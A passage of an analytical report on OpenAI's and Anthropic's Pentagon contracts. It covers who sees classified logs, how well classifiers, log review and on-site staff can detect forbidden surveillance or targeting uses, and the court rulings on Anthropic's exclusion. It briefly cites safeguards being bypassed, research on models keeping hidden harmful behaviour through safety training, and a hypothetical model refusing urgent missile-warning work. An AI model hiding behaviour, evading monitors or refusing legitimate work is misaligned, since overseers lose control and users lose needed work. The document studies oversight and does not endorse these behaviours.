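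The main detail to become public since then is the cloud provider. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, citing the New York Times, noted that OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses when it announced the deal. On 17 March, Reuters' *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* (2026) reported that OpenAI had signed a contract to sell its AI through Amazon for classified and unclassified work, which would let it carry out the Pentagon deal. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Teams With AWS to Strengthen Government Partnerships* reported that the two companies had signed the contract the previous week.

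OpenAI had therefore promised a safety stack "that we run" before it had arranged to run anything on that cloud. It then arranged to use the same cloud company as Claude Gov. OpenAI had listed cloud-only deployment among the reasons its agreement was better than earlier ones, but Claude Gov also ran in a cloud, and that didn't let Anthropic see the prompts. OpenAI's promise not to put its models on devices is still worth having, but it doesn't establish who can see the logs.

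#### Logs and cleared staff

Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has said who holds the logs of OpenAI's classified models, or whether OpenAI's staff may read them. The answer may be in the blacked-out "System Oversight" section of the contract.

OpenAI points to its security-cleared engineers and researchers. Reading classified logs requires a clearance, but a clearance only makes someone eligible to see secrets and doesn't give them access to any particular system. This is why Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts despite having a Top Secret facility clearance.

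The contract document describes the engineers' job as helping government employees set up and use the AI, The Intercept reported. OpenAI may send them to "warfighting support settings", including commands in the field. There they would learn a lot about how the military uses the model, perhaps more than Anthropic ever did. But engineers whose job is to make the system work for a commander are in a poor position to police that commander. OpenAI says separately that its safety researchers will be "in the loop", but doesn't specify what they can see or whether they can stop anything.

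#### Updating the filters

OpenAI says it will update the classifiers, but the Pentagon may control how quickly a new version goes into use. On Claude Gov, a new model replaced the deployed one only after the Pentagon and the cloud providers had tested it, and the same rule may apply to OpenAI's classifiers.

OpenAI's unclassified product suggests how long Pentagon approval can take. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that a custom ChatGPT was coming to the Pentagon's platform for its whole workforce. On 31 August, Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon had added an OpenAI product to its approved tools for unclassified work after months of security testing. A new filter is much smaller than a whole product and should take less time to approve, but even a few weeks' delay would matter if users had found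 a way around the existing filter.

#### Which model, and who can stop it

The kind of model OpenAI supplies is also secret. The contract language OpenAI says it rejected defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as models made for national security that have "minimal refusal rates". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute took the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards". The classified deal's document has a section with the same heading, on testing and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out the text, according to The Intercept.

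In September OpenAI's Nate Evans said the company's tools support national security work "while refusing uses that cross the red lines". Such refusals would add a technical safeguard to the contractual one, if the model can recognize those uses.

OpenAI has not said whether it could suspend a user or shut the model off without the Pentagon's agreement. Michael called that power an unacceptable threat when he thought Anthropic had it. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI with it anyway, or OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safety stack may cover the design of the safeguards but not interrupting an operation. The second possibility fits better with the Pentagon's insistence that no supplier may have a veto.

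OpenAI could clear up much of this, without revealing anything about military operations, by saying whether its staff receive alerts from the classifiers, whether they may read the requests that triggered them, and whether they need permission to block a user. The University of Oxford published expert comment in March making the broader point that the scope of the safeguards was uncertain because the contract was secret, and most of that uncertainty remains. OpenAI may well have more control than Anthropic had, but it has not yet substantiated its claim that it can verify its red lines independently.

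### Do autonomous weapons need a model on board?

OpenAI said that its cloud deployment "would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons, as this would require edge deployment". But only some autonomous weapons require edge deployment.

The argument has a sound basis. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and a data center, and it takes time to send a message and get an answer from a large model. If the whole exchange took five seconds, a truck moving at 36 kilometers an hour would travel 50 meters, and a drone that relied on the data center to steer would miss. A weapon that has to find and attack targets without a connection must carry its own software. According to The Intercept, The New York Times reported in August on fully autonomous drones that carry machine learning software running on Nvidia chips.

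But a weapon can steer itself on board and get its targets from somewhere else. For example, several drones could circle over a road and send video to a data center. A large model there compares the video with intelligence reports, picks out one truck, and sends its picture and position to the nearest drone. Simple software on the drone then follows the truck and strikes it, so the five-second delay doesn't matter. If the enemy jams the link before the model has chosen a target, the drone flies home, but later jamming doesn't stop the attack.

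Nobody approved the strike, so this is an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, which defines such weapons by whether a person has to intervene after activation, regardless of where the computer is. The large model chose the target while running entirely in the cloud. The drone needed some software on board, but it didn't have to be OpenAI's.

Anthropic reportedly raised this objection before OpenAI signed. During its own negotiations, it considered a compromise that would have kept Claude in the cloud and out of the weapons. An anonymous source for The Atlantic, whose account Hvylya relays, said Anthropic rejected the idea because the line between cloud and edge in modern military systems is "less a wall and more of a gradient". That argument can be judged without knowing who made it. Networks that link drones to one another can also include cloud data centers, and the armed forces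 will want to keep drones connected to the most powerful models for as long as they can because a better connection makes them more capable.

Cloud-only deployment was supposed to make up for the exceptions in OpenAI's weapons clause. But if the Pentagon approved the truck-hunting system under its directive, neither the clause nor cloud-only deployment would clearly prevent it. OpenAI would have to rely on its safety stack to detect what was happening.

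There is no public sign that the Pentagon has built such a system around any large language model, including OpenAI's. A more immediate concern is a model that recommends targets to people who then approve them too readily. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the rewriting of the directive, discussed the risks in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, where the host summed up the real danger as less about killer drones than about "generals over-trusting their dashboards". Keeping the model in the cloud doesn't rule this out, because a model in a data center can still supply information to a dashboard.

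### Claude and the Maven system in the Iran war

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after the government expelled Anthropic. The war was the first big test of what a lab can know about its model's part in a military campaign.

The Brennan Center reports that military leaders credited Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing drone footage, with greatly reducing the time needed to find and strike targets. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines many kinds of intelligence and, according to press reports, includes Claude.

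Claude was still on the Pentagon's classified networks during the six-month phase-out. In early March, Anthropic offered to keep providing its models "at nominal cost", with help from its engineers, for as long as the transition took. So the military's use of Claude during the war isn't evidence that Anthropic tried to withdraw it and failed.

Claude's role in the bombing is less certain. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command used Claude in the campaign, including for "target identification". Other outlets have linked Claude to the roughly 1,000 strikes of the first 24 hours. The Pentagon has not published an account of what Claude did, and "target identification" could mean summarizing reports about a known site, proposing new targets, or something in between.

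Nobody has established that Claude had any part in the strike that killed about 120 children at a school on the first day of the war. Press reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September.

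If Claude did help to identify targets, that would not by itself have broken Anthropic's rules. When Anthropic launched Claude Gov in June 2025, it expected the government to use the models for "operational support" as well as intelligence analysis, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Anthropic banned lethal autonomous warfare, so helping to identify targets would have been allowed as long as people chose them. Its ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans, and according to the comment from the University of Oxford, neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners.

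Anthropic had given up its place at the Pentagon to keep a limit on autonomous warfare, but during a war it couldn't check whether the Pentagon was respecting that limit by having people choose the targets. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in the school strike, he said he did not know. His answer is consistent with the court's finding that Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, but it isn't evidence either way about whether Claude was involved.

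The Pentagon and its contractors are better placed to find out. If the monitoring program on Claude Gov was running in Maven that day, it would have scored users' prompts, but Anthropic would still have no access to those scores.

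## Can software or staff recognise a forbidden military use?

Software can recognize a forbidden military use if it is evident from the request, but many of the uses the labs and the Pentagon argued over look like ordinary data analysis. They are often forbidden because of facts outside the request, such as where the data came from or how the answer will be used. People who work alongside the military are more likely to learn these facts. OpenAI has promised to have such people, but it has not said how many there are or whether they can stop a forbidden use.

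### What a request leaves out

In the "safety theater" memo, Amodei named three pieces of information that a model lacks: whether a person will review its answer before anyone acts on it, whether the data it is analyzing come from Americans, and whether customers supplied the data with consent or someone bought it "in sketchier ways", as The Decoder quoted him.

Suppose an analyst gives a model a file of phone locations and asks it to group the phones by where they spend the night. The coordinates may show that the phones are in Ohio, but not whether they belong to soldiers who agreed to carry them in a training exercise or to people whose records the Pentagon bought from a broker. The request is the same in both cases, even though the first use is harmless and the second may be the kind of surveillance Anthropic wanted to ban.

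The same is true of weapons. A request to pick out the truck that best matches a description looks identical whether the answer appears on an officer's screen or goes straight to a drone. Even knowing that a person reviews each answer would not be enough to tell whether the use is forbidden. In its principles for national security work, published in July, OpenAI warns that reviewers may defer to the system or "lack the bandwidth" to assess its answers.

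Sometimes the important use comes after the model has produced its output. CNN reported in September that the US military nearly targeted a Chinese military ship because of an inaccurate intelligence report written by AI (cited in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead*). Whichever model wrote it, the request for the report probably looked routine.

Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, has also recognized the problem. He gave the example of a tax agency staffed by AI, whose leaders could order audits of people chosen for political reasons. Even a well-behaved model might not be able to tell. Human officials go home and read the news, so they may work out what is going on.

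OpenAI's July principles make the missing facts more important. The principles also apply to the company's existing work for the Pentagon, according to *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). They prohibit "unauthorized or unconstrained" domestic monitoring, and inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people to disadvantage them. A model can detect that it is inferring someone's religion, but it usually can't determine whether anyone authorized the search or what an official will do with the result.

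On the use of force, the principles require people to make informed decisions beforehand about what type of target a system may attack, where, and for how long, but don't require a person to approve every action. This is looser than the red line OpenAI announced in February, which banned without exception the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, though OpenAI says the two are consistent. It is also harder to enforce with software, because a filter would need information about what a commander decided before the model received its first request.

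The Pentagon could supply some of the missing context. A contractor's program could label each file with its source and the name of the official who approved the work, and a filter could check the labels. That would help catch careless or unauthorized use. But the Pentagon would write the labels, so the lab would be trusting the organization it was trying to check.

### OpenAI's case for several layers

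OpenAI says it doesn't depend on any single safeguard. In February it described a "multi-layered approach" that combined its safety stack, cloud-only deployment, cleared staff and the contract, on top of existing law. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told employees OpenAI would also control which models it deployed and where.

Of these layers, four might notice a forbidden use while it is happening or afterward. Each has different information to work with:

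| Safeguard | What it can examine | What it is best at catching | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refusals | The conversation and any attached documents | Requests that state a forbidden purpose | Forbidden work that looks like routine analysis |
| Classifiers | A request, its answer, or a short series of them | Known kinds of dangerous content | Uses with no distinctive content |
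| Later review of logs | Many requests over days or weeks | Patterns, such as repeated searches for people in one city | What people did with the answers outside the system |
| Staff on site | Conversations with users and knowledge of their projects | A project with a forbidden purpose | Work that nobody shows them |

A model's refusals come from its training, and it can also respond with a question before helping. A classifier is a separate program, so it is easier to update, and it can block a request or flag it for human review. Reviewing logs is slower and usually can't prevent the first violation, but it is the only one of the three technical methods that can show how separate requests are connected.

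Combining the layers helps most if they fail for different reasons. As an invented example, suppose refusals, classifiers and log review each miss half of all forbidden requests. If their failures are unrelated, only one forbidden request in eight gets past all three. But if distinguishing half of the forbidden requests from permitted ones requires information not available to any of the three, all three will miss that half, and so will any other filter that uses the same information.

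Barak argues more specifically that safeguards don't have to be perfect to prevent mass surveillance, because it takes place on a large scale. If a surveillance project makes ten requests and a classifier has an independent 20% chance of catching each one, it will catch at least one of them 89% of the time.

They may not be independent, however. If the classifier misses the first request because the file doesn't show where the data came from, it will probably miss the other nine for the same reason. A person reading the logs would have a better chance, because an office that works through one American city after another is suspicious even if each request looks normal. But a single request can cover a file on a million people, and then there may be no pattern to notice. The argument from scale is also little help with autonomous weapons, where one forbidden use could kill someone.

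### How accurate are classifiers?

The best-known tests of classifiers involve requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. In early 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers on 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get past Claude's safeguards. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, but Claude also refused about 0.4 percentage points more of its ordinary traffic. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that an improved version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

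The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had examined, though doing so was getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

These results show that a lab can build a good classifier for some dangers, and that Amodei's "80% safety theater" would be far too harsh a judgment of classifiers in general. But he was writing about military use, where there are several reasons to expect worse results.

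In chemistry and biology, the danger is mostly in the text itself. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a classifier can look for them. A classifier can't recognise surveillance this way, because a list of names and addresses may be a payroll or a list of dissidents.

Members of the public rarely ask chatbots about nerve agents, so a classifier for that subject raises few false alarms. Military users routinely ask about weapons, targets and people under surveillance, so a classifier sensitive to those subjects would raise many more false alarms on a military network than on a consumer chatbot.

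The accuracy of a surveillance classifier is also harder to measure. Testers score a classifier on requests they have already sorted into allowed and forbidden. The labs and the Pentagon have not agreed on whether analyzing purchased data about Americans counts as mass surveillance, so two sets of testers could give the same classifier very different scores.

Barak accepts that surveillance will need different methods from biology. He sees hacking as another hard case, because legitimate and malicious requests for code can look alike. He wants labs to evaluate surveillance risks through the same general process they use for biology and hacking. That seems sensible, but OpenAI has not published accuracy figures for any classifier that looks for domestic surveillance or autonomous targeting. Without them, its confidence that mass surveillance "cannot happen" is hard to trust.

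### What if 100 requests in a million are forbidden?

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if forbidden requests are rare. Suppose a military network handles 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are forbidden, and a classifier catches 90% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Each day it would flag 90 forbidden requests and about 5,000 permitted ones. These numbers are invented because nobody has published real ones.

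The classifier catches 90 forbidden requests. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of the 999,900 permitted requests, or about 5,000, so only 1.8% of its roughly 5,090 flags are correct.

If missing context cuts the share of forbidden requests it catches from 90% to 20%, the number of false alarms stays the same, but only 20 of about 5,020 flags, or 0.4%, are real. The last two rows of the table use a false alarm rate of 0.05%, the rate at which Anthropic's newer classifiers refused ordinary traffic.

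| Forbidden requests caught | False alarm rate | Flags a day | Real ones | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 5,090 | 90 | 1.8% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 5,020 | 20 | 0.4% |
| 90% | 0.05% | 590 | 90 | 15% |
| 20% | 0.05% | 520 | 20 | 3.8% |

In the first case, if the lab blocked every flagged request, it would interrupt about 5,000 pieces of legitimate military work a day. The Pentagon probably wouldn't accept that, especially during a war. The lab could instead let the requests through and have someone check them afterward, but a violation might then be over before anyone looked at it.

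At five minutes each, reviewing 5,090 flags a day would take about 424 hours, which would fill an eight-hour shift for 53 people every day of the week. All would need security clearances. Each would review 96 flags a day and find fewer than two real ones, and people can easily start dismissing alarms that are almost always false. If missing context had cut detection to 20%, a reviewer would see a real one about once every two and a half days and would still have to recognize it.

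Five minutes per flag is also optimistic. The reviewer has the same text as the classifier, and that text often won't show whether the use is forbidden. The reviewer might have to ask the unit where its data came from or who approved the work. If that took an hour per flag, the lab would need more than 600 reviewers.

Better classifiers would solve much of the staffing problem. At the lower false alarm rate, about six people could check every flag, spending five minutes on each. But if the classifier caught only 20% of the forbidden requests, the other 80 would still get through every day. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't help, because they would see only the flagged requests.

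A lab could make better use of its reviewers by grouping flags from the same project or checking the riskiest users first. It could also use AI as a reviewer. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) supports this, arguing that manual oversight of the government's use of AI "cannot scale". An AI reviewer would save a lot of labor, but it would need access to more than the request, such as records of where the data came from and what the model's answer triggered.

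### Who are the people "in the loop"?

OpenAI promised in February to send security-cleared engineers to help the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". It has not explained what it meant by that phrase, which usually describes a person who must approve an action before it happens. OpenAI is unlikely to have meant that its researchers would approve each request on a busy military network. The company also has not said how many cleared staff it has.

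Amodei told his staff that Anthropic already used engineers in much the same way, and that they could cover only a small fraction of requests. A supporter of OpenAI's plan could reply that this coverage might be enough to discourage a unit from attempting a violation, if it created a real risk of discovery. Engineers can also learn things that software can't. One who helps connect the model to a new database will probably find out where the data came from, which might be more useful than a classifier's score on every later request.

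Anthropic's experience suggests that having engineers on site doesn't guarantee they can see much. In March the blogger thezvi, drawing on public and private sources, wrote that Anthropic's engineers "were able to monitor queries" to Claude Gov and that its classifiers could refuse requests. In August the court found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and that its monitoring program could not block them. If a well-connected observer could be wrong about this, the presence of OpenAI's engineers alone doesn't show that they will have access.

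What OpenAI's staff would be entitled to block is also uncertain. According to thezvi, both sides cared about the contract's wording partly because of a belief that an "all lawful use" clause would make it illegal to design safeguards that refuse lawful requests. He did not say the belief was correct. If it is, OpenAI's staff could block a lawful use only if the contract specifically banned it. The March amendment contains such a ban, but only on deliberate surveillance of Americans.

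#### Yager, Zier and Driscoll

OpenAI has since hired people with experience of military affairs. Sarah Yager became its first human rights and responsible deployment lead in June. She told a conference in October that she had hesitated to take the job, and the interviewer suggested it might have been a "branding exercise", in other words safety-washing.

Yager said she brought in international experts to try prompts about "really high stakes engagements", and engineers then adjusted the models based on the responses. She also described working with researchers on how the models respond to the laws of war. Forlini reported that, by Yager's account, nobody had done this kind of testing before. If so, OpenAI had not done it when it signed the Pentagon contract in February.

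This work should make a model better at recognizing plainly illegal requests, such as one to attack a building that the prompt identifies as a hospital, but it can't help if the prompt calls the hospital a barracks. It is also unclear whether the Pentagon uses the adjusted models, and testing a model is different from monitoring how soldiers use it.

There is little public evidence that Caroline Zier decides what the military may do with OpenAI's models, despite the headline of Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The article, published in November to promote a conference where she was due to speak, gives her title as lead for national security strategic initiatives. It doesn't mention when she was appointed or any authority over the contract, the classifiers or the cleared staff.

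Zier worked on defense policy for over 15 years, and her last post was deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, according to Broadband Breakfast. Someone with that background is more likely than a software engineer to understand what an unusual request is for and whom to ask about it. She was also on the customer's senior staff, which could make her more sympathetic to its point of view. Her background doesn't show whether she could stop a use she objected to.

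In November OpenAI also appointed Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, as a senior counselor. His duties include advising on how advanced AI can strengthen national security and helping OpenAI's teams understand what national security institutions need. The announcement didn't describe this advisory role as a check on the Pentagon.

#### Leaving oversight to the government

In February OpenAI promised to "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines, but its later statements are more modest. In its July principles, OpenAI accepted that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. It said government officials should be able to oversee high-risk uses, with audit logs and misuse classifiers as additional measures "where the risk warrants". In August it wrote that it "does not perform an oversight role over the government, nor should it".

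The statements don't strictly contradict each other, because OpenAI could verify its own red lines without overseeing the government in general. But a reader of the February post would have expected OpenAI itself to catch a violation, while the later documents give most of that responsibility to public officials.

A good argument for this division of labor is that an inspector general may be able to demand the purchase records for a dataset, or question the officer who used it, to get the context that a classifier lacks. OpenAI has offered oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. It also plans to test tools that would let these bodies examine the inputs, outputs and actions behind a decision made with AI.

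However, this doesn't replace the independent check that OpenAI advertised. The participating agencies will control the evidence and findings, and only authorized government officials will have access to them. If one of these reviews uncovered a forbidden use of OpenAI's model, OpenAI might never hear about it.

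## What happens to a lab that enforces its limits?

The Pentagon can stop doing business with a lab that insists on its limits, and can also bar its contractors from using the lab's models in military work. Only Anthropic has tested this. In August 2026 a judge in California ruled that the government had punished it illegally. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a very similar penalty under a different law. OpenAI says its remedy is to end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms, but no lab has tried this yet.

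### Can OpenAI walk away?

A company can usually stop work if a commercial customer seriously breaches their contract, but the standard disputes clause in US federal procurement contracts obliges a supplier to keep working while it argues with the government. The supplier first takes its complaint to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the agency. It can then appeal to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims, but an appeal can take years.

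A supplier may stop work if the government's own breach is serious enough. But if a judge later decides there was no such breach, the government can treat the supplier as in default and charge it the extra cost of finding a replacement.

These rules may not bind OpenAI. Its classified deal amended its 2025 prototype agreement, which was an "other transaction agreement" rather than a procurement contract. The standard disputes clause isn't automatically part of such an agreement, so the two sides can write their own. They could have let OpenAI suspend service as soon as it suspected a breach, or copied the usual duty to keep working. OpenAI has not published this part of the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether its right to terminate is strong or nearly useless.

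If the Pentagon buys access to OpenAI's models through an ordinary contract with Amazon, the duty to keep working could fall on Amazon, and OpenAI's freedom to withdraw would depend partly on its agreement with Amazon.

#### Who decides whether a secret use was a breach?

Suppose OpenAI learns from one of its engineers that a military unit has used its model to list American protesters from purchased phone records. OpenAI complains, and the Pentagon replies that the unit was looking for foreign agents and found the Americans incidentally. The Pentagon holds the evidence, and the unit can continue while the two sides argue.

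OpenAI could sue, but the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence that would endanger national security. The Supreme Court dealt with this problem in 2011, in a case about the A-12, a stealth aircraft that the Navy had canceled 20 years earlier. The Navy said the two builders had defaulted, while the builders said the government had wrongly kept stealth technology from them. The Court held that judges couldn't settle the question without exposing secrets, so the builders kept more than $1 billion that the government wanted back, and the government did not have to pay them anything further.

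The same approach might protect a lab that had already withdrawn, because the government could have trouble recovering money from it. The approach would be little help to a lab that wanted a judge to stop a forbidden use. Ending the contract might not stop the use either, since a model already running on classified servers can keep working without the lab's involvement.

### Two bans under two laws

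Anthropic refused to give up two limits that were already in force, and offered to help the military switch to another supplier. It did not accuse the Pentagon of breaking its terms or withdraw Claude, so it did much less than OpenAI says it could do itself. President Trump still threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out.

Civilian agencies also began cutting off Claude within hours of Trump's post on 27 February, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The government's personnel office blocked access to it. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The agency that looks after nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

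Hegseth then made two formal findings, both dated 3 March, that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. He relied on a different law for each, so the company had to sue in two courts. In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) noted that it did not receive one of the findings until 19 March, more than two weeks after the ban took effect.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
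| Origin | Defense law for fiscal year 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a system | Similar acts, as well as extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What can the Pentagon protect? | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
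| Which court heard the case? | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August | Upheld 2 to 1, 25 September |

Congress passed the older law after a foreign intelligence service got malware onto the Pentagon's classified networks through a USB drive, according to Lawfare. The law was meant for hostile suppliers, many of them foreign, so it doesn't give suppliers the usual right to a hearing. Instead, the secretary must consult officials, find in writing that no milder measure would be enough, and explain this to Congress.

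The 2018 law normally gives a supplier notice and a chance to respond, but an agency can postpone both if national security is at urgent risk. The Pentagon used this exception. Lawfare explains that a company has 60 days after notice of an exclusion to challenge it in the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed its challenge on 9 March, the same day it sued in California.

### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

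Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. In August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had retaliated against it for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused the older supply chain law.

#### Retaliation

Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government could then escape liability by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway.

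Lin thought the government's own words made the motive plain. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Under Secretary Emil Michael complained in his memorandum of 2 March, the only analysis behind the designation, that the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The timing also suggested that motive, since Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal.

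The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms in silence. Lin noticed that in another filing, the government said it feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. She inferred that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms. This is one of her weaker points, because Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February had offered to spare Anthropic if it accepted, and lawyers wrote that filing months later.

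At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government could lawfully cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

#### No basis to expect sabotage

Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition of a supply chain risk. She read the law as aimed at covert acts, such as planting malicious code, but Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms. She found no "articulable basis" to believe that the company would sabotage a model.

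The government's account of the danger also changed. In March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Within a week, he dropped that claim and wrote only about the risk that Anthropic could tamper with future versions. The government eventually conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

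The government's other conduct didn't suggest that it feared sabotage by Anthropic. The day after the designation, Michael told Amodei that a deal was "very close". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its powerful new model, and agencies began preparing to use it.

The Pentagon had skipped required steps as well. Its own regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote the assessment instead, one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. Hegseth sent congressional committees six identical letters that didn't discuss any milder measure.

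#### What the ruling left alone

Lin's ruling protects a supplier's right to argue in public without punishment, but it does not require the Pentagon to keep buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes. She wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her order allows it to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. Anthropic also lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

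### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

The appeals court had been less sympathetic from the start. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the Pentagon's choice of AI during a war, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reported. Anthropic therefore remained shut out of the Pentagon under the 2018 law even while Lin's order blocked the other measures.

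At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao focused on how unpredictable AI models are. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," Katsas said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box".

Katsas wrote the opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Rao joined it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to use Claude was a security risk covered by the Act. The majority held that a company can "manipulate" a model by shaping it through training, whatever its motive. The Pentagon didn't have to show that Anthropic was hostile or planned to deceive anyone.

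The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, not because of its speech (Reason headline, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

#### Do the two rulings conflict?

Both rulings can be right about the meaning of "supply chain risk" because they interpret different laws. A court can find that Anthropic is not an "adversary" likely to "subvert" a system and still find that it is a "person" who might "manipulate" a product.

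The two courts' accounts of the government's motive are hard to reconcile. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, in the same dispute, but one court attributed the government's action to Anthropic's speech and the other to its contract terms. There is good evidence for both explanations. Hegseth's ultimatum concerned a contract term, and Anthropic could probably have avoided the designation by signing. But a refused term doesn't explain why the government tried to stop every defense contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, or why it announced this on social media with a string of insults. Most likely, the refusal caused the break and Anthropic's public campaign made the punishment harsher.

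#### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of civil rights cases, reports that she argued Anthropic "did fall within" the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. The summary is probably missing a "not", because the majority upheld the exclusion on the grounds that Anthropic fit the definition, and the summary gives no other reason for her dissent. Henderson had also strongly criticized Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May.

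#### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth denied it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

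*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for important parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it was worried about. The criticism has some force, because every lab shapes its models through training. If training can count as manipulation whatever the motive, the definition does little to separate a dangerous supplier from a normal one, and in practice the secretary would decide which is which.

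The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because that court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

### What exclusion has cost Anthropic

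Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50% to 100%. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company with doubts about being associated with it. These were in addition to the lost and reduced contracts it had described in March.

The government answered that Anthropic was thriving, citing news reports of its growing revenue in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the measures, so it was poor evidence of what would have happened if every federal agency and defense contractor had been forced to drop Claude.

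The multibillion-dollar loss that Anthropic warned of therefore mostly didn't happen. The wider ban lasted only four weeks, though some customers had left by then. Anthropic's more lasting loss is its Pentagon business, along with some work for the Pentagon's contractors. Anthropic is growing fast enough to survive that, but a smaller supplier might not survive it or be able to afford months of litigation in two courts.

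### Why the Pentagon won't depend on such a supplier

The Pentagon's best argument is that Anthropic's values could affect a military operation even if the company means no harm. Suppose a headquarters relies on a model to sort warnings of incoming missiles, and the supplier releases a new version trained to be more cautious about anything connected with killing. The Pentagon tests it on hundreds of sample tasks and finds nothing wrong. Then, in a real attack, the model declines to rank the launch sites because it treats the request as choosing targets.

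The government made a more suspicious version of this argument in court. According to an Anthropic filing quoted by Law & Crime, Hegseth's "true concern" was that the company would secretly build limits into a model before delivery and that testing might miss them.

This worry has some technical support. In 2024, Anthropic researchers showed that a model trained to hide a harmful behavior could keep it through standard safety training. Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were a mild real-world example, since the agency had to wait for Anthropic and its partners to fix the problem.

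However, the same thing could happen with a model from OpenAI, Google or xAI. OpenAI says openly that its tools block uses that cross its red lines. Anthropic differed by telling the Pentagon no, in emails and then in public. A supplier that objects openly, despite serious harm to its own interests, gives the Pentagon less reason to fear secret sabotage than one that agrees to everything.

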